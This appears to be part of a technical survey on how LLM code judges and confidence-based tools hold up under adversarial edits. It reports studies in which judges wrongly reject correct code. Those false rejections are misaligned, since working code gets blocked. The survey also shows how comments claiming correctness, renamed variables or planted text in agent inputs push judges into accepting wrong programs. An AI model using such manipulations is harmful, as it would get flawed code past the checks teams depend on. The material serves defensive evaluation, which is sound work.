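In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether superficial changes to code affect these verdicts. They used 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one wrong solution per problem. They removed the original comments, then altered each program in six ways, one at a time. Six models judged every version, writing out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

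The table shows how far each change moved the share of correct verdicts on average, whether up or down. The averages for the comments about correctness and expertise are calculated from the paper's full results.

| Change to the program | Usual effect on the verdict | Average shift, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Comment claiming that the code is correct | More often "correct" | 16.2 |
| Comments misdescribing what the code does | More often "incorrect" | 15.3 |
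| Comment presenting the author as a beginner | More often "incorrect" | 5.6 |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | More often "correct" | 4.3 |
| Added function that never runs | No clear direction | 3.1 |
| Comment presenting the author as an expert | Slightly more often "correct" for some judges | 1.7 |

With 200 programs per group, a shift of 1.7 points is three or four programs, so the effect of claimed expertise may be due to chance. The claim of correctness had a much larger and more consistent effect. It made every judge accept more programs, both correct and incorrect, in all five languages.

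Moon and colleagues added the claim to both correct and wrong programs, but an attacker would add it only to wrong ones. The judges assessed each program separately, so the published figures also show the effect of such an attack. The table gives the results for Python, with equal numbers of correct and wrong programs.

| Judge | Correct programs accepted, no claim | Wrong programs accepted, no claim | Wrong programs accepted, with claim | Accepted-set error, no claim | Accepted-set error, claim on wrong programs only |
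|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 36.9% | 49.0% | 30% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 36.5% | 48.2% | 31% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 19.3% | 34.7% | 23% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.0% | 16.5% | 41.9% | 25% | 46% |

Overall accuracy can hide this damage. When all the Python programs carried the claim, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, because the model had been rejecting half of the correct programs and now accepted most of them. If only the wrong programs carried the claim, its accuracy would fall to 54%, barely better than guessing. A robustness test that alters every program and reports one accuracy figure could therefore show an improvement even though the model accepts more wrong programs.

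Comments that misdescribed the code had the opposite effect. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%, its largest drop. The effect resembles an underconfidence attack, but it could also happen by accident when a developer changes a function and forgets to update its comments.

Giving variables random names raised the share of wrong Python programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 19.3% to 31.0%, even though such names make code harder for people to read. Moon and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with random names of different lengths. It became stricter with single-letter names but more lenient with names of two or more letters, and its leniency increased with length.

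Adding more unused functions also made Gemini accept more wrong Python programs. It accepted 36.5% of them in their original form, 43.2% with one unused function and 53.4% with eight. The eight functions made the programs more than five times as long, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

The judges' written reasoning didn't reliably prevent these errors. In the paper's examples of claimed correctness and expertise, the judge's reasoning about a wrong program was sound, but its verdict was still that the program was correct. In the renaming example, the reasoning was wrong too.

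Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases and work through them before judging. With this step, the claim of correctness increased acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but accuracy on unaltered code fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Gemini only reasoned about what the tests would produce, so it could make the same mistake there as in its reading of the code. Running the tests would provide evidence that doesn't depend on that reading.

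None of these changes was adaptive, so the results may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may respond differently.

### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that judges often make the opposite error on unaltered code. They took a correct and a buggy solution to each of more than 700 short Python tasks and asked five models whether each solution met the task's requirement. With one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. With another, they also had to explain the answer, and with the full prompt they had to explain it and correct the program if the answer was no.

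The table shows the results for the 164 tasks from HumanEval. Each cell gives the figures for the three prompts in that order.

| Judge | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2%, 58.5%, 73.2% | 2.4%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6%, 23.2%, 34.1% | 8.5%, 7.3%, 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2%, 34.1%, 36.0% | 2.4%, 1.2%, 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3%, 86.6%, 84.1% | 17.1%, 6.7%, 6.1% |
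| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35.9%, 31.1%, 48.8% | 6.7%, 14.6%, 4.9% |

Asking for an explanation made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, but it made Mistral more lenient towards both correct and buggy code. Gemini became slightly more accurate on both. With the full prompt, GPT-4o accepted four fewer buggy programs but rejected 77 more correct ones. Coverage fell from 38% to 13%, and the error rate among accepted programs fell from 3.2% to zero. A team might accept that trade-off for code that handles payments, but its reviewers would receive a lot of working code.

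The smaller differences between prompts may not be reliable. When Jin and Chen reported results for the full prompt again as the baseline for another experiment, Claude rejected 46.0% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 36.0%, and Gemini rejected 25.0% instead of 34.1%. With the lower figure, Gemini's apparent increase in strictness disappears. GPT-4o's rate was 70.7%, so its large increase remains.

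The experiment also doesn't show that careful reasoning makes judges worse. The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the written explanation couldn't inform the verdict. The request itself, to justify or repair the code, changed the verdict. Moon and colleagues' judges reasoned before answering, and a direct comparison would need to test both orders on the same programs.

In 48.2% of 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the models claimed a general error in the logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the description. Sometimes the explanation contradicted the verdict. In these cases, GPT-4o had usually rejected code that it described favourably, while Gemini had usually accepted code despite listing faults in it. A tool could refer such cases to a person, but it would miss wrong verdicts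 with consistent explanations.

Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running both the original program and the judge's proposed fix. They overturned a rejection if the original passed the tests and the fix either failed them or behaved the same way as the original. The average rejection rate for correct HumanEval programs fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though some judges accepted slightly more programs with bugs. Part of this gain follows directly from using the benchmark's own tests, and a team that already has good tests has less need for a judge.

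Both studies tested GPT-4o, which erred more towards accepting code in one and rejecting it in the other. On the unaltered Python contest programs, it rejected 15.3% of the correct solutions and accepted 36.9% of the wrong ones. On HumanEval with the simplest prompt, it rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions and accepted 2.4% of the wrong ones. The programs, bugs and prompts all differ between the studies, so an operator can't treat the model as generally lenient or strict and correct for that.

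Judges that give grades also make errors in both directions. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code completion, analysed 50 cases in which a judge model disagreed with human annotators. The judge's score was too high in 31 cases and too low in 19. Some scores were too high because the judge rewarded extra code that nobody had requested, and some were too low because it penalised unusual but correct code.

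### Correcting the pass rate

An operator who knows how often a judge errs can correct its overall pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives this formula for the true share of correct outputs:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of outputs that the judge accepts, q₀ is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, and q₁ is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. For GPT-4o on the unaltered Python programs, q₀ is 0.631 and q₁ is 0.847. GPT-4o accepts 60.8% of the programs, and the formula gives 50%, which is the true share of correct programs.

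If an attacker adds a claim of correctness to every wrong program, GPT-4o accepts 66.9%. The old error rates no longer apply, so the formula gives an estimate of 63% correct when only half of the programs are. As with recalibration, the operator would need labelled examples of the attack to fix this. Even then, the formula would correct only the total and would not identify which accepted programs are wrong.

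Asking a judge model for a second verdict may not reveal its mistakes. Zhao and colleagues measure consistency by giving a judge the same case twice and counting how often the verdicts match. A tool could treat a mismatch as a sign of uncertainty, but a misleading cue can cause the judge to make the same mistake both times. Similarly, a misleading prompt can cause a model to generate several programs that all produce the same wrong answer.

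In the main experiment, judges chose the better of two pieces of code, with notes about the candidates' presentation or origin. The largest shift for a GPT-based judge came from a distracting note, which lowered its accuracy on generated tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Swapping the order of the candidates can expose a preference for whichever comes first, but it wouldn't remove a cue attached to one of them.

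### When the checks themselves mislead

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit by Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), found a similar problem with other checks that teams use as evidence. It tested three methods meant to make models write safer code. CodeQL, a static analyser, labelled between 64.8% and 98.5% of their output secure. Unit tests for both behaviour and security found that only 3.0% to 13.3% was secure and worked, and much of the code CodeQL had labelled secure didn't work at all. Even without an attack, CodeQL overstated the share of secure, working code by a factor of 7.4 to 21.6.

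Tessa and colleagues then reversed the security advice in the prompts' comments or rewrote the comments as a student's questions. They report that 3.4% to 17.6% of the output was secure and working after these changes, compared with 7.0% to 15.5% before. These figures are meant to count only code that passed two static analysers, a GPT-4o judge and the unit tests, yet most are higher than the share that passed the unit tests alone. For two of the three methods, the figures match GPT-4o's verdicts almost exactly. The share that passed the unit tests fell more clearly, to between 1.3% and 4.8%.

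For the remaining method, PromSec, reversing the advice raised the share of code that GPT-4o judged secure from 20.6% to 26.7%, while the share that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%. The two measures differ partly because code that doesn't run also fails the unit tests. The audit examines checks used as evidence of security, not uncertainty estimates, but it matters for calibration because a confidence score fitted to CodeQL's labels would predict CodeQL's approval.

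### Verdicts without probabilities

Most of these studies record a verdict, a grade or a choice between two candidates. Moon and colleagues don't report the model's confidence in its verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o give a confidence score when it checked whether explanations matched verdicts. That score concerned the explanation, not the correctness of the code, and they don't report its calibration.

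Research on language-model judges in general measures confidence. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence substantially exceeded their accuracy. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses probes of internal states to estimate confidence, so that a system could send uncertain cases to people or to a more expensive judge. Neither paper focuses on code. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested stated the probability that a patch was correct, but nobody had altered the patches to influence that estimate. Tessa and colleagues recommend that security judges report confidence and that researchers test these judges with prompts designed to mislead.

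The effect of a changed verdict on selective prediction is hard to judge without probabilities. The claim of correctness made GPT-4o accept about 12 more of every 100 wrong Python programs, but its confidence in the new verdicts might be too low to pass a tool's threshold, as with renaming attacks on detectors. The claim might also raise GPT-4o's confidence in the 37 wrong programs it had already accepted, which would not appear in a count of changed verdicts.

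## Which robustness tests exist for uncertainty methods

A test can reveal a rise in confidence only if it records confidence before and after the edit. As the table shows, most tests of code models either make no edit or don't record confidence.

| What the tester changes | What the tester measures | Run on code? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (undisturbed calibration) | ECE, Brier score, AUC, sometimes accepted-set error | Often, for example by Spiess and colleagues and by Kaddour and colleagues |
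| The wording of a prompt or answer | The change in confidence when the meaning stays the same, and when it doesn't | Rarely. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* recorded token entropy for reworded tasks |
| The source of the data (distribution shift) | ECE or inclusion rate on the new data | In a few studies, such as the transfer of Platt scaling between coding tasks |
| Names, comments or structure of the code, with the same behaviour | Usually the label or the pass rate | Often, but Le and colleagues are unusual in also measuring confidence |
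| Whatever moves the uncertainty estimate most (adaptive attack) | Confidence or uncertainty, sometimes accepted-set error | No known example. Published attacks target image classifiers and question answering |

### Same meaning, same confidence

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria for a confidence score. The score is robust if it stays the same when someone rewords the instructions and the answer keeps its meaning. It is stable if answers with the same meaning get the same score, and sensitive if answers with different meanings get different scores.

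A simulation shows why calibration can't replace these criteria. Each simulated question has a difficulty d between 0 and 1, and each answer to it is right with probability 1 − d. One estimator returns 1 − d for every answer. Its ECE is 0.01 and its AUROC is 0.83, yet it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence. A code tool with such an estimator would give high confidence to every patch for an easy bug, so an attacker could get high confidence for a sabotaged patch just by choosing an easy bug.

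Xia and colleagues measure the three properties as follows:

robustness = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence across prompts

stability = 1 − average standard deviation of confidence within the largest group of equivalent answers

sensitivity = average of |Δ(largest, smallest) − Δ(largest, largest)|

Each average is taken over the questions. "Largest" and "smallest" refer to the largest and smallest groups of equivalent answers to a question, and Δ is the mean difference in confidence between answers from the two groups in brackets. If eight of ten answers are "Paris", each with 90% confidence, and two are "Lyon", each with 60%, stability is 1 and sensitivity is 0.30. If all ten answers had 90% confidence, stability would still be 1, but sensitivity would be 0.

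The experiments covered ten confidence methods and 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used 1,000 test questions from each of four factual question sets. The researchers reworded the instructions in ten ways, and separately drew ten answers to each question from an unchanged prompt. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were equivalent. The table gives averages over the models, mostly for SciQ, a set of science questions. The last column is for PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity.

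| Method | Source of the score | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | Sensitivity, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Token probabilities | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Boosted probability | Dominant token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Platt scaling | Rescaled sequence likelihood | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
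| Verbal confidence | Score written by the model | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Calib1 | Separately trained classifier | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Attention score | Attention heads | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | Hidden states | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| SAPLMA | Probe at the answer's last token | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | Probe at the question's last token | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

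Nearly all the methods are robust and stable, but most barely respond to a change in the answer's meaning. P(IK) can't respond at all, because it takes its score from the question before the answer exists. It still came first when Xia and colleagues combined the rankings on all their measures. A code probe at the last token of the prompt would have the same limitation, because it would give every program written for that prompt the same score.

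The sensitivity measure uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether the better answer got the higher score. In the simulation, an estimator that picked 0 or 1 at random, weighted by the question's difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as P(True) on SciQ. Only its low stability, 0.72, distinguished it from P(True).

The measures also depend on how widely a method spreads its scores, so a method can look robust just because its scores hardly vary. On SciQ, Platt scaling cut the sensitivity of sequence likelihood from 0.17 to 0.04 and raised its robustness from 0.94 to 0.99, while AUROC stayed at 0.68. Rescaling moved the scores closer together without reordering them. An operator would learn more from the share of outputs that a rewording moves across the tool's threshold.

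The robustness calculation also leaves out the most dangerous rewordings, those that make the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. It includes a prompt only if the model's answer to it means the same as the answer to the default prompt.

Xia and colleagues tested only factual questions in English and left out methods based on agreement between samples, such as semantic entropy. But their three measures require only a way to tell which outputs are equivalent, not correct answers, so they could be applied to coding tasks without a reference solution. A tester could check equivalence by running the programs instead of asking GPT-4o.

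### Sensitivity compared with stated uncertainty

A model whose output changes under harmless edits ought to be uncertain about that output. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a score for each input x:

SUA(x) = S(x) − λ · H(x)

The score is S − λH. S is the average divergence between the model's output probabilities for an input x and for randomly edited versions of x. H is the entropy of the output probabilities for x, and λ is a weight with a suggested default of 1. A high score means that the output changes a lot when x is edited, although the model's entropy is low, and a tool would then defer. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary model answers with 98% confidence, S is 0.34 and H is 0.02, so the score is 0.32. After the paper's proposed training, S is 0.11 and H is 0.14, so the score falls to −0.03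 and the tool accepts the answer.

The evidence for the score is weak. On question answering, Hiremath and Hiremath report an AUROC of 0.741 for predicting errors, compared with 0.658 for agreement among samples and 0.621 for the ordinary model. They don't name the models or datasets, so nobody can repeat the experiment. The 0.741 also comes from a model trained with their new objective. When they removed both new terms from the objective, AUROC was 0.621 again, so these results don't show that the score helps without retraining. In a more direct comparison, also on an unnamed model, 85.2% of accepted answers were right at 80% coverage with the new score, compared with 82.1% with entropy.

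The paper also claims to prove that the score limits the worst-case error under edits, but the proof contains two mistakes. First, it assumes that λH ≥ ψ(H), where ψ(H) is a lower limit on the error at entropy H, and concludes that −ψ(H) ≤ −λH. Multiplying an inequality by −1 reverses it, so the correct conclusion is −λH ≤ −ψ(H). Second, the proof replaces the largest change in the output with the average change, S, which can be much smaller, so the result is no longer an upper limit.

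Suppose a detector is 99% sure of its verdict. Of 100 permitted renamings, 99 leave its probabilities unchanged and one changes them to 50% each. The largest change in the verdict's probability is 0.49, but the average is 0.0049. Entropy is 0.056, so with λ = 1 the score is about −0.05, and the tool gives no warning.

The score might still catch some attacks. If an attacker found one rare renaming that made a detector confidently wrong, most further renamings would change the verdict, and S would be high. But an adaptive attacker would look for a version that the detector still misjudges after further renaming, so that S and H are both low. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that their score gives no signal when the meaning of an input changes but the output stays the same, as when a detector gives the same confident verdict before and after a bug fix.

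They suggest extending the method to code generation, but this would require new definitions of S and H. The entropy of a whole program is usually much higher than that of a single label, so the same λ could make nearly every score negative.

### When the measure of correctness is unreliable

AUROC, ECE and accepted-set error all depend on knowing which outputs are correct. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) examines common ways of deciding this for question answering. Some measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, while others use a judge model. These measures often give different results, and the choice between them can change which uncertainty method looks best.

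A researcher can make an uncertainty method rank higher by choosing a favourable measure of correctness. In a comparison of 14 methods, minimum token probability ranked in the top three in 12.5% of cases when correctness was averaged over several judges, and in 50% with the most favourable measure. Even answer length, used as an uncertainty score, rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

Random mistakes in the correctness labels do a different kind of damage. If each label is wrong with probability p, the measured AUROC becomes:

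AUROC′ = AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p

If half of the outputs are right and 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. The drop can be larger when most outputs are right. If 90% are right, the same error rate means that half of the outputs labelled "wrong" are right, and the measured AUROC falls to about 0.65. Random mistakes affect all methods alike, so the methods keep their ranking with enough data, but systematic mistakes can change it. For example, a correctness measure that tends to mark long answers wrong favours any uncertainty score that rises with length.

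Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend calculating the result separately for several judges and prompts, then averaging. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation of the result, and using more than about ten added little. Where a task allows an exact check, they use that instead, such as BigCodeBench's unit tests for code. Two scores performed well on these tasks but less well elsewhere: the probability of the model's most likely answer, and EigenScore, which measures how far the internal representations of several answers spread.

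Another test measures whether uncertainty rises as more and more of the words in the passage that a question is about are shuffled. The best methods on this test differed from the best on the others. Adjusting a score for answer length helped here but made results worse in practically every other setting. A method's success at detecting damaged input is therefore little evidence that it can separate right answers from wrong ones.

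A test can understate an attack's effect if the attacker's text influences the measure of correctness. In the earlier example of 100 patches, an attack raised 10 wrong patches above the threshold, and the error rate among accepted patches rose from 6% to 21.7%. Suppose the attacker did this with a comment claiming that the code is correct, and the tester used a judge model to decide which patches were right. If the comment also misled the judge about five of the 10, the tester would measure an error rate of only 13.3%. Unit tests avoid this problem because comments don't affect how a program runs, although they can still miss a vulnerability.

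### Suites that disturb code tasks

Researchers have built large collections of altered coding tasks, but usually record only whether the model's code passes its tests. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem et al., 2025) applied 34 kinds of change to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval and the 974 in MBPP, producing 38,692 altered inputs. Twenty-eight of the changes come from ReCode, an earlier suite for code, and six from OpenAttack, a toolkit for attacks on ordinary text. The study tested six models, including CodeLlama and Llama 3.

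The changes alter characters, words, or whole sentences and statements in the code, task description or comments. One turns the function name `rolling_max` into `rolLing_Max`. Others replace a variable's name with a random string or rewrite a `for` loop as a `while` loop. Changes to words caused the most trouble, and changes to whole sentences generally caused the least.

The suite reports three numbers. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks before a change, then fails 10 of those 40 but solves four others after it. The robust pass rate is 34%, the share of tasks solved after the change. The robust drop is 15%, the relative fall from 40 to 34. The robust relative is 14%, the share of tasks whose result changed in either direction. None of these numbers measures whether the model's confidence fell on the 10 tasks it no longer solves, which determines whether a tool would have deferred them.

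The results format includes a field for the average log-probability of the model's output, but Liu and colleagues report that its value was "None" throughout. The models are open, so their token probabilities are available, and filling in this field would give a basic confidence score for every original and altered task.

A fair comparison also requires the altered task to mean the same as the original. Liu and colleagues checked about 380 altered inputs by hand and found that ReCode's changes generally kept the meaning. Some of OpenAttack's synonyms and character changes altered the meaning or made the text hard to process, for example by replacing "e" with a lookalike from another alphabet. When a model fails on such an input, it may be because the task has changed.

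The threat model describes an attacker who watches the model's output and refines the input accordingly. The suite applies each kind of change once to each task, regardless of its effect, so it doesn't simulate such an attacker.

### Average change and worst case

A test with random edits estimates a tool's average confidence in wrong outputs over the edits the tester might draw. An attacker wants the permitted edit that makes this confidence highest, and can reach that maximum, or get close, by trying many edits and keeping the best.

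The robustness measure from *Calibration Is Not Enough* averages over questions, so it can be high even when an attacker can raise the model's confidence in some wrong answers. Suppose a tester rewords each prompt in ten ways. On 90% of the questions, no rewording affects the confidence. On the other 10%, the model's answer is wrong, and one rewording raises its confidence from 50% to 95%. The standard deviation of the confidence is 0.135 on those questions and 0.0135 on average across all questions, so robustness rounds to 0.99, as high as any value in the table above. But an attacker who tries all ten rewordings can get a wrong answer past a 90% confidence threshold on one question in ten.

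An adaptive attack gives only a lower limit on the worst case, unlike a certified bound. If an attack fails, the tool may be resilient or the attack's search may have been poor. The tester can check the search by running it on a deliberately weak tool, where it should succeed.

Random edits remain useful for estimating how well a tool handles the different ways honest developers write. They also serve as a control for the attacker's search.

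### A sound test of a code tool

A tool might accept a program without review if its confidence is at least 90%. To test it, the tester needs both correct and wrong programs, identified by evidence outside the tool, such as an input that triggers the bug. The tester sets the threshold on separate, unaltered programs and keeps it fixed. Otherwise, the tester could choose a threshold just above the attacker's best score and make any attack look harmless.

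For each wrong program, the attacker gets a number of attempts set in advance and submits the version with the highest confidence. The tester runs the original and the altered version on the same inputs, including the one that triggers the bug. If their behaviour differs, the edit may have fixed the bug or created another, so the altered version can't count as a success. When the attacker edits a task description instead, the model may write a different program each time, so the tester checks each program against the original requirement, using tests withheld from both the attacker and the tool.

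The table shows invented results for 300 correct and 300 wrong programs. The attacker edits only the wrong ones.

| | Originals | One random edit | Best of 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 30 | 33 | 75 |
| Coverage | 35% | 35.5% | 42.5% |
| Accepted-set error | 14.3% | 15.5% | 29.4% |

One random edit would increase the error by about one percentage point, while the search doubles it. Because each altered program is paired with its original, the tester can also count how many programs crossed the threshold in each direction. To test for underconfidence attacks, the attacker would edit the correct programs and look for the version with the lowest confidence. The main sign of a successful attack would be a fall in coverage.

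Accepted-set error also depends on the share of submissions that are wrong. If 90% of submissions were correct, the same acceptance rates would give an error of 1.8% for the originals and 4.4% after the search. A report should give separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong programs so each team can calculate the error for its own mix of submissions.

### How many trials the test needs

A strict tool might accept none of the attacked programs, but that doesn't prove that its rate of false acceptance is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false acceptance in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

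(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With no false acceptances in 100 trials, the bound is about 3%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 trials with no false acceptances (299 by the exact formula). A single false acceptance raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so reaching 1% would then take about 470 trials.

Each trial must use a different incorrect program and include its own full search. Three hundred renamings of ten functions are not 300 independent trials, and bugs from the same project may also be related.

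Even a 1% acceptance rate can be too high. If an attacker submits 100 different bad patches and each has an independent 1% chance of being accepted, the tool has a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

The bound applies only to similar programs under the same attack, because the 300 trials sampled programs, not attacks. If the attacker in the test could rename variables 50 times, the bound may not hold after 5,000 renamings or an added comment. The image defence that Carlini and Wagner got past would have done well in such a test before they adapted their attack to it. The tool also needs retesting after each update, because its confidence scores can change.

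### Protocols for agents

A coding agent works through many steps, so a single confidence score at the end may come too late. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) proposes measuring calibration at several checkpoints during a run. At each checkpoint, the estimator gives the probability that the run will succeed, and the tester compares it with the final outcome. The rule for choosing checkpoints must not depend on the estimator, so that a method can't benefit from checkpoints that favor it.

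The simplest version combines all the checkpoints into one ECE, which can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 100 runs reach step 5, and 80 of them eventually succeed. Half of the runs finish before step 30, all successfully, and 30 of the 50 that reach step 30 succeed. If the agent always states 73% confidence, this matches the combined success rate of 110 out of 150, so ECE is close to zero. But the agent is 7 points underconfident at step 5 and 13 points overconfident at step 30.

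In Lin and colleagues' experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, combining the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. They recommend also reporting expected calibration error (ECE) for each stage of the run, with the number of runs it is based on. Because few runs last long and small groups tend to have a high ECE by chance, they compare the results with those of a simulated estimator that is perfectly calibrated at every step. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

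Checkpoints would also help when testing an attack. If an agent reads a misleading log file at step 12, the tester can compare its confidence just before and after. The comparison also shows whether a warning comes before the agent does something irreversible, such as deleting data. The metric doesn't require an attacker, but a tester can calculate it separately for ordinary runs and runs with planted text.

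*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty about the agent's own actions from uncertainty about what users and tools send back. An attacker's text would usually reach the agent through these messages. In tests on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent's model estimated this second kind poorly. Its uncertainty about the user's messages differed markedly from that of the model that wrote them.

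Token probabilities, entropy and verbal confidence poorly predicted whether GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5 would complete a task, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.69. It is also difficult to find the point where an estimate goes wrong, because only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed evaluate every turn.

Their framework leaves out hostile messages from users and tools, which they list as a limitation, but they warn that an attacker could manipulate uncertainty thresholds to get past safety filters. To test this on a coding agent, a tester could run each task twice, once with and once without misleading text in a file the agent will read, and compare coverage and the error rate among accepted outputs at a fixed threshold.
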